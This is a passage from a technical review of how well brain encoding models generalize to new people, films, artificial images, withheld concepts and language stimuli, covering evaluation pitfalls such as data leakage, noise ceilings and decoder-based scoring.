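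### New people as well as new films

All of the scores so far come from the four people who supplied the training data, but someone assessing a new video usually wants to know how other people would respond. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on datasets with 25 people and tested it on four other datasets with 695 people, of whom 262 watched films and 433 listened to stories.

Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicted each group's average response more accurately than most individual participants' recordings did. It did best on film recordings from 176 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. Its predictions had a correlation near 0.4 with the group average, about twice the median participant's. These recordings were also the least noisy of the four sets, because the project used a stronger scanner and repeated its stimuli more often.

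Beating the median participant is a low bar, as explained earlier. If people differed only in noise, a median of 0.2 would imply a correlation of about 0.045 between any two people's scans and a ceiling of about 0.94 for the group average. TRIBE v2's normalized score would then be about 0.42 as a ratio of correlations, or 18% of explainable variance. By this rough estimate, TRIBE v2 fails to predict most of the group's shared response to these films.

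The people, scanners and particular films in the test were all new to the model. But its training data already included films and spoken stories, and none of the test datasets was built around AI-generated material. The test therefore measures generalization to new people more than to new kinds of content.

The team also fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on individuals, using one pass through half of each person's recordings, up to a maximum of one hour. Accuracy on that person's remaining data rose in every dataset, to between two and four times that of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. The linear model had at most an hour of data, while TRIBE v2 had already trained on about 450 hours, so much of the advantage may come from the extra data. In one of the two film datasets, each person watched only one film, so the fine-tuning and test recordings must have come from the same film,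 and the model could have adapted to the film as well as to the viewer.

### Linear against nonlinear models

Researchers disagree about whether a more powerful model helps or hurts on new films. Abdollahi and colleagues gave the same visual and audio features to a linear regression and to a model that used attention, the mechanism in transformers that weighs some moments more heavily than others depending on their content. On *Friends*, the attention model scored 0.218 and the linear model 0.212. On the new films, the attention model scored 0.098 and the linear model 0.105, and the linear model did better for all four people. The researchers conclude that the attention model had overfitted to the style of *Friends*. The differences are small enough that another training run might change them, although the agreement across all four people makes chance a less likely explanation.

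d'Ascoli and colleagues found a much larger effect in the other direction: TRIBE lost 0.08 without its transformer. They report this only for held-out sessions of the training material, however, so it doesn't contradict the finding about new films. For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues built a linear rival with the same features and the same training data, and the transformer won on every training dataset. But the linear version combined information over only nine scanner samples, while the transformer had a window of 100 seconds. The comparison therefore changes the length of the window as well as the linearity, and a linear model with a longer window might have closed part of the gap.

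The two groups' models also take different inputs. Abdollahi and colleagues used one visual and one audio network, each processing 1.49 seconds at a time, and gave their model the preceding ten samples, about 15 seconds. They dropped the transcript because features from BERT, an older language model, hadn't improved accuracy. TRIBE uses the transcript, and its score kept rising as the team gave its language model more of the preceding words. An attention model has less to gain when it receives only 15 seconds of picture and sound.

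MedARC's entry is better evidence that linear models can generalize. It combined features from five pretrained networks, including two that process pictures and text together, and passed them through a filter over time and a linear map. *MultiFlow* retrained MedARC's model, TRIBE and VIBE once each on the same features from ten networks. It also compared two versions of its own 24-block transformer. The first is trained with the standard method of minimizing squared error. The second, MultiFlow itself, is a generative model that learns to turn random starting points into plausible brain responses, and its prediction is the average of five such responses.

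| Model | Map from features to brain | *Friends*, season 7 | New films | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression baseline | Linear | 0.203 | 0.090 | 44% |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Linear | 0.212 | 0.105 | 50% |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Attention | 0.218 | 0.098 | 45% |
| MedARC, one copy | Linear | 0.306 | 0.205 | 67% |
| VIBE, one copy | Transformer | 0.298 | 0.197 | 66% |
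| TRIBE, one copy | Transformer | 0.267 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 24-block network, squared error | Transformer | 0.269 | 0.132 | 49% |
| *MultiFlow* | Same network, generative | 0.316 | 0.208 | 66% |
| TRIBE, 1,000 copies | Transformer | 0.320 | 0.215 | 67% |

Linear models have both the highest and the lowest share in the table, so linearity alone does little to predict a model's share. The two versions of the 24-block network use the same features and nearly the same architecture, yet the one trained on squared error lost half its accuracy and the generative one lost a third. This supports the concern of Abdollahi and colleagues that a large model can overfit to the training films, but it also shows that a different training method can prevent much of the loss.

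Features matter too. MedARC's linear model scored about twice as high on the new films as Abdollahi and colleagues' linear model, though the two also pool data across people differently. The single-copy result for TRIBE is probably too low, since *MultiFlow* warns that TRIBE's way of combining features suits the three networks its designers chose, not a mixture of ten. Even so, a single linear model with good features came within 0.01 of TRIBE's full ensemble on the new films, so there is little evidence that unfamiliar films require a nonlinear map.

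### Learning to predict Super Mario players

Unlike film viewers, who sit still and all see the same thing, video game players act and change what appears on the screen. In *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) studied five people who each played *Super Mario Bros.* in the scanner for about 15 hours. The researchers fitted encoding models on runs from 20 levels, then tested them on other runs from those levels and on two levels kept out of training.

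The team mostly used small networks as feature extractors. These shared the same design, with about 600,000 shared parameters each, and were trained on the game in different ways. One learned to play by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress through the level. Others learned to predict a participant's button presses, and others to reproduce the features of ResNet, a much larger network trained on photographs. For comparison, the team included ResNet itself and an untrained network with random weights. They then used ridge regression to map each network's activity to brain activity.

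On new runs of familiar levels, the reinforcement-learning network did best, but what a network was trained to do changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. One of the study's reviewers said the untrained network explained 6 or 7% of the variance in the fMRI signal, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25, close to the Algonauts scores. ResNet did no better than the untrained network. Paugam and colleagues also recall an earlier experiment in which they predicted players' brain activity from the contents of the game console's memory. A model can evidently score respectably on familiar levels without features that resemble anything in the brain.

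On the two new levels, accuracy fell sharply for every network. The reinforcement-learning network did best, followed by the untrained network and then the button-press networks. The copy of ResNet often scored below zero. Yet the new levels largely reuse the same characters, scenery and rules, so the visual change is smaller than from *Friends* to a silent film.

The score below zero needs careful reading, because this study used $R^2$ instead of correlation. $R^2$ is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for, and it also penalizes predictions of the wrong size. If the measured response has variance 1, and the prediction has the same mean, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $r$ with the response, then

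$$R^2 = 2rs - s^2.$$

With $r = 0.3$, a prediction with $s = 0.3$ gets an $R^2$ of 0.09, while one with $s = 0.7$ gets −0.07 because its swings are too large. A negative $R^2$ on the new levels could therefore mean that the model predicted the wrong pattern, or only that it got the size of the swings or the average level wrong. Paugam and colleagues call the result a complete failure to generalize, but the score alone doesn't establish that.

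*eLife* published the study with its reviews. The editors called the paper valuable and the evidence on familiar levels solid, but rated the evidence for brittleness on new levels "incomplete". The paper's title attributes the brittleness to training networks from scratch, but the reviewers pointed out that the untrained network and the pretrained ResNet also failed. The editors suggested that the ridge regression may have overfitted instead, and Paugam and colleagues themselves wrote that the regression generalized poorly.

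One reviewer rejected that explanation because the regression had been fitted to neither the familiar test runs nor the new levels. But it had been fitted to other attempts at the same 20 familiar levels, so it could rely on combinations of pixels that recur in those levels and are absent from the new ones. The reviewer also suggested that the two held-out levels are unusual, which is harder to dismiss. Scores varied widely even among the familiar levels, and scores for the reinforcement-learning and button-press networks were closely correlated across levels (0.88 to 0.99). Something about each level, perhaps how reliably it evokes brain responses, seems to affect the score more than the choice of network does. The study reports no noise ceilings by level, and two levels are too few to average out such differences.

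Paugam and colleagues propose large pretrained models that handle both vision and action as the solution. Another reviewer noted that their own results barely support this, since ResNet was trained on far more data than the small networks and still did no better than random weights. The film results give more support to pretrained networks, but those networks were trained on video, sound and language, whereas ResNet was trained only to label photographs.

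## Tests on artificial pictures and held-out kinds of image

A new film differs from *Friends* in its pictures, sound, language and pacing, so it is hard to trace a drop in score to any one of them. With still pictures, researchers can change a single property such as contrast, or withhold a single kind of object from training, and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Gratings, noise and words

The best-controlled test in humans uses NSD-synthetic, a set of 284 artificial pictures in eight classes. Gifford and colleagues showed these pictures to the participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

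| Class | Pictures | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral gratings | 112 | Striped patterns that vary in orientation and fineness |
| Coloured noise | 64 | Random textures in 16 hues |
| Single words | 40 | Words of two lengths at five positions |
| Noise | 16 | Random grey textures |
| Contrast | 16 | Scenes faded to between 50% and 4% of full contrast |
| Phase coherence | 16 | Scenes with their structure partly or wholly scrambled |
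| Manipulated scenes | 12 | Scenes turned upside down, reduced to pure black and white, or drawn in outline |
| Natural scenes | 8 | Ordinary scenes in greyscale |

The team first checked whether brain responses to the artificial pictures differed from responses to photographs. They plotted the responses on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar ones close together. Responses to the artificial pictures formed a separate cluster, while responses from two ordinary photograph sessions overlapped. The separation therefore probably comes from the pictures rather than a change between sessions.

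Their encoding model was a linear regression from the features of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to the response at each point on the cortical surface. They trained it on photographs, then tested it on new photographs and on the artificial pictures. In both early and higher visual areas, it explained less of the explainable variance on the artificial pictures than on the new photographs. Each set of pictures had its own noise ceiling, so noisier recordings can't account for the difference, which makes this result firmer than those from the film tests.

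Models that had performed similarly on photographs also performed differently on the artificial pictures. The team tried three more networks. One was a vision transformer, a newer design than AlexNet. The other two, ResNet-50 and MoCo, share an architecture, but ResNet-50 learned to label photographs, while MoCo learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph.

| Networks compared | Better on photographs | Largest gap | Better on artificial pictures | Largest gap |
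|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and the vision transformer | AlexNet in early visual areas, the transformer in higher ones | 10 points | The transformer in both | 25 points |
| ResNet-50 and MoCo | MoCo in early visual areas, ResNet-50 in higher ones | 5 points | MoCo in both | 10 points |

The gaps are measured in percentage points of explainable variance at the spot on the cortex where they were widest, so typical gaps are smaller. The reversals in ranking matter more than the size of the gaps, because someone who chose a network for early visual cortex by its score on photographs would have picked AlexNet, which predicts the artificial pictures worse.

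Gifford and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, are more robust models of visual cortex than networks trained on labels, but one pair of networks is limited evidence for such a broad claim. There is better evidence for the more general point that a test on familiar pictures can miss large differences between models. They cite a separate study by St-Yves and colleagues, which used the same artificial pictures and found that models without a hierarchy of visual areas predicted responses best. On photographs, whether a model had a hierarchy had made much less difference.

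It is unclear how far these results apply to AI-generated images. Three quarters of the pictures are gratings, coloured noise or words, and a spiral grating differs from a photograph much more than most AI images do. The pictures also mostly activate early visual areas, so they only weakly test models of the regions that respond to objects, faces and places.

The photographs also stayed on the screen longer, for three seconds with a one-second gap, compared with two seconds and a two-second gap for the artificial pictures. Longer displays usually evoke larger responses, but the team scored the models with correlations, which ignore the overall size of the response, so the timing shouldn't have affected the scores much. For the same reason, the test can't show whether a model predicts the right amount of activity for an unfamiliar picture, which anyone comparing the predicted activity for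 a photograph and an AI image needs to know.

### Unfamiliar colour and contrast

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports large failures of generalization using only photographs. Its dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains the responses of seven macaques to 8,233 photographs over 109 sessions. Electrodes in the brain recorded neurons firing, mostly in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps monkeys recognize objects.

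For each session, the team ranked the photographs by hue, contrast, saturation, brightness or colour temperature. They withheld the top quarter, the bottom quarter or a band in the middle, and fitted a ridge regression to the rest. They repeated this with features from eight pretrained networks. As a baseline, they withheld a random quarter of the photographs.

Accuracy fell for every network whenever the withheld photographs came from the top or bottom of a ranking. With the top quarter withheld, models kept between 20% and 66% of the explained variance they reached on the random quarter. The lowest figure came from a vision transformer on the most saturated photographs, and the highest from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on photographs with high colour temperatures. As ratios of correlations, these figures are 45% and 81%. TRIBE kept 67% of its correlation on the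 unfamiliar films, so withholding saturated photographs can reduce a model's accuracy by a larger share than moving from a sitcom to a silent film and a wildlife documentary.

Madan and colleagues point out that the networks had probably seen many vivid and high-contrast photographs in their own training. If so, the weak point is probably the regression, which had to predict how neurons respond to vivid pictures after learning from duller ones.

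Unfamiliar subject matter reduced prediction accuracy much less. In a shorter version of the study, *DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize* (2024), the same team withheld a random set of object categories, and the model kept 84% of its explained variance. It kept 46% when they withheld the photographs with the highest hue values, 44% for contrast and 20% for brightness. This suggests that brain responses to an AI image with an odd colour palette may be harder to predict than responses to one of an unfamiliar animal.

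But these ratios may exaggerate the failure. The team describes a single noise ceiling for each neuron, calculated across images. If they calculated it from all the photographs rather than only the withheld ones, it will be too high when the withheld photographs evoke less varied responses. Suppose signal and noise have equal variance across all photographs, so a perfect model explains half of the total variance. If the signal's variance is half as large among the most saturated photographs and the noise is unchanged, a perfect model explains a third of the variance there. It would appear to keep only 67% of its accuracy even though it had generalized perfectly.

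The team also looked for a way to predict the loss from the images alone, without any new recordings. Let $u_j$ be a network's features for test image $j$, and $v_k$ its features for training image $k$. The measure is the average distance from each of the $n$ test images to its nearest training image:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_k\left(1-\frac{u_j\cdot v_k}{\|u_j\|\,\|v_k\|}\right).$$

This distance had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.45 across the splits by colour, brightness and contrast, and −0.49 across splits that the team built from the distance itself. Squaring these values gives only about 20–24% of the variation in rank, although Madan and colleagues call distance a strong predictor. Some of the remaining variation must come from differences between monkeys and electrodes, so the correlation could be stronger within one session. The shorter version, which used fewer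 sessions and one network, gave a correlation of −0.76.

A distance like this is easy to calculate for a batch of AI images and could help researchers spot when those images differ too much from a model's training data for its predictions to be reliable. It isn't precise enough to correct an individual prediction. It also comes from work on neurons in monkeys that saw each picture for 83 milliseconds, and nobody has calibrated it for human fMRI.

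### Networks that cope better with unfamiliar pictures

One possible remedy is a feature extractor that handles unfamiliar pictures well. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 image-recognition networks. They rated each by its effective robustness, meaning how much better it recognizes altered pictures than its accuracy on ordinary ones would suggest. They measured each network's similarity to the brain by checking whether pairs of pictures that the network represents similarly also evoke similar fMRI patterns.

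Networks that were more robust to changes in texture resembled early visual areas more closely, on both natural and artificial pictures. In higher visual areas, more robust networks were more similar to the brain only when the fMRI came from artificial pictures. This fits the finding from NSD-synthetic that testing with photographs can miss differences between networks. But the study measured similarity without fitting an encoding model, so it doesn't show that a more robust network would reduce the losses described above.

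*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) applied a related idea to decoding. Its decoder recovered pictures from fMRI more accurately when it predicted the features of a CLIP network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. No one has tested whether such features also help an encoding model predict responses to unfamiliar pictures.

### Withholding every animal

*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* examines unfamiliar subject matter in more detail by withholding a whole concept from one person's training data. The test covered four participants and twelve broad concepts, such as animals, vehicles and food. For the first participant, withholding animals removed 1,934 of 9,000 photographs.

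The team compared an encoding model with MindEye2, a decoder that reconstructs pictures from fMRI. They scored the decoder by running an object detector on its reconstructions to check whether they contained what the participant had seen, such as a zebra. To score the encoding model, they passed its predicted fMRI to a separate copy of MindEye2, whose training data included the tested concept, and ran the detector on those reconstructions too.

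When a concept was left out of training, the encoding model kept 87% of the recall it had when trained with the concept, but the decoder kept only 22%. The smaller training set doesn't explain the decoder's drop. In a check on the first participant, a decoder trained on all the photographs had a recall of 0.462 for animals. Removing 1,934 photographs without animals lowered this only to 0.456, while removing the 1,934 with animals lowered it to 0.015.

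Both models rely on networks pretrained on many pictures of animals. The encoding model first uses its network to turn a picture of a zebra into features that the network already represents well. Only the map from those features to voxels has to be learned from brain data, so weights learned from other pictures can carry over to the zebra. The decoder uses its pretrained networks last, so it must first learn which brain patterns correspond to animals, and it has no examples of those patterns from that person.

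The team tested this explanation by using several encoding models to generate extra training data for a decoder. Even ridge regression on a frozen pretrained network produced useful data, but a network with random weights produced almost no useful data. An encoding model that used the same pretrained network as MindEye2 also did well, so the choice of network can't explain the difference. SynBrain, an encoding model that passes its predictions through a component trained only on fMRI, gave little benefit. The team suspects this component, which was never trained on responses to the withheld concept, but hasn't tested it in isolation.

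The 87% figure comes from a fairly lenient test, because other participants' training data still included the concept. When the team removed the concept from everyone's data, the encoding model kept 66% of its recall, yet its average correlation with the measured fMRI fell by only 0.014, to 0.337. The usual encoding score can therefore barely change while a model loses a third of the recognizable information about one kind of object.

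Another test decoded real scans rather than predicted fMRI. The team added predicted responses to pictures of the missing concept to MindEye2's training data, and its recall on real scans rose from 0.096 to 0.288. A decoder trained on real responses to the concept reached 0.443. In a control on one participant, the team paired the same pictures with responses predicted for pictures without the concept, and most of the benefit disappeared. The predictions must therefore contain some correct information about objects missing from the person's training data.

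All the test pictures were still ordinary photographs of the kinds of things that appeared in the network's pretraining data. An AI-generated image of an invented creature would be a harder test if the network represented it poorly.

### Grading predicted fMRI with a decoder

Several recent studies judge encoding models mainly by whether a decoder can recover the picture from their predictions. *MindSimulator* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that voxel-by-voxel scores can favour a prediction that is close at every voxel but has lost the overall pattern, much as a blurred image can have small pixel errors and still be unrecognizable. It therefore passes the predicted fMRI to the decoder MindEye2 and compares the reconstructed picture with the original. *NeuroFlow* (2026) also evaluates its predictions this way, and *StimFlow* reports scores for the decoded pictures alongside voxel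 correlations.

The most common decoding scores measure how often a reconstruction resembles the original more than a distractor does, judged by a vision network's features. Chance performance is 50%.

*BrainJanus* (2026) demonstrates this problem with a prediction that contains no information about the brain. It takes the original picture's features, adds zeros until there are as many values as voxels, and treats the result as predicted fMRI. A decoder can recover the features exactly by removing the zeros. This prediction scored 100% on all four identification measures, above the 90–97% reported for *MindSimulator*.

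The padding trick only works with a decoder built to undo it. A decoder trained on real scans and then frozen, like the one in *StimFlow*, could probably recover little from a list of image features padded with zeros. But a subtler problem remains. Bao and colleagues train their encoding model to bring its internal representation of fMRI close to CLIP's features, and MindEye2 also reconstructs pictures by way of CLIP. The model could therefore learn to put CLIP information where the decoder can use it, whether or not real voxels carry it there. Correlating the predicted responses with measured ones would immediately expose the padding trick and at least limit the subtler problem.

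Scores decoded from predicted fMRI can exceed those from real fMRI, although *BrainJanus* and *StimFlow* both treat the real-fMRI scores as an upper limit. In the concept study, a MindEye2 trained only on real scans recovered animals with a recall of 0.484 from real fMRI and 0.559 from predicted fMRI. The team attributes the difference to the lack of trial-to-trial noise in predictions. A decoded score close to that of real fMRI therefore doesn't prove that the predicted responses are nearly correct.

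The identification scores are also insensitive to missing objects. When MindEye2's recall for withheld concepts fell by 78%, its CLIP identification score fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%. A reconstruction can evidently be identified by its general setting and layout even if it lacks the right object.

The result also depends on the decoder. Linear regression scored 90.1% on one identification measure in *StimFlow* and 65.9% on the same measure in *BrainJanus*. Both used the Natural Scenes Dataset, and their scores for real fMRI were close, at 96.9% and 94.7%. The decoder probably explains much of the gap, since *StimFlow* uses MindEye2 and *BrainJanus* appears to use its own, though the regressions may have differed too. Decoded scores from different papers therefore can't be ranked against one another.

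The objection to voxel scores is also weaker than it looks. *BrainJanus* puts the highest possible correlation below 0.65 because responses vary from trial to trial, but that figure is the correlation between repeats. The ceiling for a perfect model is the square root of that figure, which could be as high as 0.81. The concept study also tested a measure that compares whole patterns without a decoder. It checks how often a predicted pattern matches the measured response to the correct picture among other pictures of the withheld concept. Unlike voxel correlation, this measure ranked the encoding models in order of their usefulness for training decoders. The comparison covered only one participant and one concept, so the team presents it as exploratory.

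### AI images beside matched photographs

None of these experiments used realistic AI images. The closest match is an EEG study by Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, which had 109 participants in two rounds. The team used standard photographs from emotion research, of subjects such as victorious athletes, neutral objects and injuries. They generated an AI counterpart for each photograph, 60 in the first round and 120 in the second, using a prompt based on a description of the photograph. They checked the first set by hand for realism, equalized the brightness of all the pictures, and didn't tell participants that some were AI-generated.

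Emotional pictures normally evoke a larger positive voltage than neutral ones about 400 to 800 milliseconds after they appear, and a stronger drop in the brain's 8–13 Hz rhythm. AI pictures produced both effects, but more weakly than the originals. Across pictures, responses to the originals correlated strongly with responses to their AI counterparts.

That correlation is weaker evidence about individual pictures than it seems, because the set mixes emotional and neutral scenes. The responses would correlate even if each AI picture matched only the emotional category of its original. The AI pictures may have had weaker effects because they looked slightly wrong, or because the prompts lost some of what made the originals upsetting or pleasant. The generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Cascade, are also several years old.

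Beliefs about a picture's origin can change the response even when the picture is the same. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, showed 30 people real faces and told them that some were deepfakes. Participants rated smiles as less positive and took longer to judge them when the faces were labelled fake. The EEG showed the usual early differences between smiling and neutral faces when the faces were labelled real, but the fake label altered this pattern. An encoding model that receives only the picture must predict the same response under either label, so at least one of its predictions will be wrong.

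Other studies of synthetic faces are less useful for this question. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) selected AI faces that people reliably recognized as artificial. *Real and Deepfake Face Recognition* compared EEG responses to real and synthetic faces, but had few participants. *Hyperrealistic neural decoding for reconstructing faces from fMRI activations* (Dado et al., 2022) recorded fMRI while people looked at faces from an older type of image generator, and used the recordings to train a decoder.

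No published study appears to have tested an encoding model on both AI images and matched photographs. Such a study would need a separate noise ceiling for each set, as in NSD-synthetic. It should also test whether the model predicts the difference in response between each AI image and its photograph, since a model could score well on both sets by predicting only what the two responses have in common. Gilbert and colleagues have released their AI images and processed recordings, but copyright prevents them from sharing the original photographs. Researchers with access to those photographs could run a first version of this test with an existing EEG encoding model.

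## Tests on speech, other sounds and text

An encoding model can score well without representing any language if sentences from the same passage appear in both the training and test data. Neighbouring sentences in a story share a topic, and the responses to them share slow changes in the scanner signal and in the reader's alertness. Image experiments have less of this problem because the photographs appear in a more or less arbitrary order, so the response to one helps little in predicting the response to the next.

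### A model with no language in it

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The best one, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that human comprehension also depends on prediction.

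Some earlier studies had divided sentences into training and test data at random. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) checked how much this mattered, mainly using fMRI recordings of people reading passages of three or four sentences. They gave each sentence its own feature, then blurred the features within each passage so that nearby sentences had similar values and sentences from different passages had nothing in common. These features encode which passage a sentence belongs to and roughly where it falls, but nothing about its words. With random splits, the features predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments, and 62.7% in the other.

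A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share $a$ of the variance in a voxel's responses is common to all four sentences of a passage, and the rest is independent. Predicting one sentence's response from the average of the other three then gives a correlation of

$$r = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a + (1-a)/3}}.$$

If $a$ is only 0.2, the correlation is 0.29, about as high as TRIBE's raw score on films. The shared part isn't necessarily noise, since sentences on one topic may evoke similar responses. But this method could not predict responses to a passage that was not in its training data.

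Holding out whole passages removes the leak, and the wordless model then scores zero by design. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero on the passages. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more than 40 models. On the passages, the GPT2-XL layers that scored best under random splits tended to score worst when whole passages were held out. The correlations between the two sets of layer scores were −0.60 to −0.86. The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction also disappeared when the team compared only models that use context. Leakage can therefore change which model or layer appears best, as well as raise the scores.

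### What position and word rate explain

Much simpler features predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL did, even when whole passages were held out. Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity. The table gives the share of variance explained, averaged over voxels and participants and not corrected for noise. Rows that cover several kinds of feature show the score for the best combination.

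| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Also static word embeddings | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Also word senses and sentence structure | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| All of the above | 0.032 | 0.045 |

A static word embedding represents a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. Adding these embeddings to position and length brought the score to about four fifths of GPT2-XL's in the first experiment and slightly above GPT2-XL's in the second.

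Hadidi and colleagues found much the same using position, word rate (the number of words per brain measurement) and a different set of static embeddings. Together these accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% of the variance the model explained in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface as people read single sentences, and for nearly all of it in fMRI of people listening to stories. Results were similar for three other language models.

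Position and word rate also explain why networks with random weights had scored surprisingly well, which some researchers had taken as evidence that the transformer design is itself brain-like. These two features accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained. Feghhi and colleagues traced part of the untrained network's score to its first layer, which turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. The sum of these outputs over the words of a sentence therefore grows with the sentence's length. The network also adds a code for each word's position, and this code works without training.

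The overlap doesn't prove that the brain responds to position instead of language. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the sentence's meaning, so position may track comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues leave this open. The distinction matters less for new text, because a model that has learned how responses change between the first and last sentence of a short passage has partly learned the layout of one experiment, which a generated story of another length may not share.

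### The case for language-model encoding

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on encoding models of story listening, reviewed a draft of the Hadidi paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that random splits had undermined the 2021 results but warned against dismissing the whole field. The three datasets are small, with ten, five and five participants, and two of them use short or isolated sentences. The 2021 study also kept only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Nastase pointed out that such areas may be uniformly active during any sentence, which would leave little variation for a language model to predict.

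Other studies that properly separated training and test data have found that models better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. One used fMRI data from 100 people, and another had a small group each listen to five hours of stories. Many studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate.

The published version of the Hadidi paper supports Nastase's view that the flaw is uncommon. Of 28 language studies that used other datasets, only one split its data at random. TRIBE's tests also avoid the problem, because they withhold whole episodes and films. Fewer studies control for position, however. An earlier study found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of stories, and Hadidi and colleagues suspect that story datasets in general may contain one.

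Researchers still disagree about what language models capture once these problems are fixed. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) fitted encoding models to the brain responses of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French, and the models predicted those responses in all three languages. But neither how unexpected the words were nor how much each language model layer compressed its input explained which layers predicted the brain best. The study suggests that the predictions succeed mainly because language models and the brain represent word meanings in corresponding ways.

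*From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their match to the brain rose with their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than with their world knowledge or reasoning. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict the brain poorly while keeping their ordinary language modelling intact. These models got worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and syntax, which would be surprising if the match depended only on position and word rate.

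If word meanings account for most of an encoding model's accuracy, the model should predict brain responses well for a new story in ordinary vocabulary, but less well for text whose effect depends on how the words are combined.

### Sentences chosen to raise or lower activity

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested an encoding model on new sentences and new people at the same time. They studied the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, that respond strongly to language and little to other input. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. The team averaged the responses across the left-hemisphere network and the five people, then fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from GPT2-XL features. On held-out sentences, the predicted and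 measured responses correlated at 0.38. Dividing by the noise ceiling of 0.56 gives a normalized correlation of 0.68, which corresponds to 46% of explainable variance.

The team then used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. They showed new participants the 250 sentences with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest, along with ordinary sentences. In a smaller experiment, they altered sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response.

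| Test | New participants | Sentences meant to raise activity | Sentences meant to lower activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences, mixed order | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Selected sentences, grouped by type | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Altered sentences, mixed order | 2 | +57% | No reduction |

The percentages are changes relative to the response to ordinary sentences. In the first test, they correspond to shifts of only 0.27 and −0.29 standard deviations, which implies that the average response to an ordinary sentence was only about 0.3 standard deviations. The model correctly predicted the direction of the change in both tests of selected sentences, which is strong evidence because neither the sentences nor the people were used to fit the model. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the team presented the sentences.

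In the first test, predicted and measured responses to single sentences correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and at 0.30 across the 1,000 ordinary ones. The first correlation is higher partly because the 500 selected sentences widen the range of responses. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that the highest possible correlations were 0.62 and 0.39, which would put the model at 69% and 77% of the maximum.

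Those ceilings came from a simulation that added noise to the model's predictions. Ridge predictions usually vary less than the true responses, so these ceilings are probably too low. If both groups were equally reliable, the ceiling of 0.56 for the average of five people corresponds to about 0.46 for the average of three. The normalized score on ordinary sentences would then be about 0.65 instead of 0.77. That is close to the 0.68 in the original group, so the model seems to predict responses in new people almost as well.

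The altered sentences were less successful, probably because many of them read like lists of words, which the model had never been trained on. Jumbled words may also be a poor way to suppress the network's activity, since the team found that surprising, ungrammatical and implausible sentences evoked stronger responses.

The selected sentences fit this pattern. For example, "Turin loves me not, nor will" was selected to raise activity, and "We were sitting on the couch" to lower it. Anyone who treated high activity in the language network as a sign of good writing would therefore reward awkward prose.

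### Stories written by a language model

All the selected sentences came from existing texts. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured brain responses to stories written by a language model, and targeted single voxels instead of the whole network. They first fitted encoding models to the brain responses of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. For each chosen voxel, they ran a large set of one- to three-word phrases through its encoding model and kept those with the highest predicted responses. A language model summarized these phrases in a short label, such as "food preparation", then wrote stories in which each paragraph centred on one voxel's label. The same three people read these stories in the scanner.

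| Target | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels, three people | 41 of 51 | Stronger response to its own paragraph than to the others |
| Known brain regions, one person | 8 of 8 | Significantly stronger response |
| Telling three place-selective regions apart | 2 of 3 | One region responds significantly more than the other two |
| Small prefrontal patches, one person | 47 of 73 | Significantly stronger response |
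| Small prefrontal patches, another person | 21 of 128 | Significantly stronger response |

About half of the voxels would have succeeded by chance, so the result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Still, the average increase was significant in each of the three people. It was 0.198 standard deviations, and the team estimated that the largest achievable increase was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. The stories therefore produced about a quarter to a half of the possible effect. The models had learned from spoken stories, so their predictions also carried over from listening to reading.

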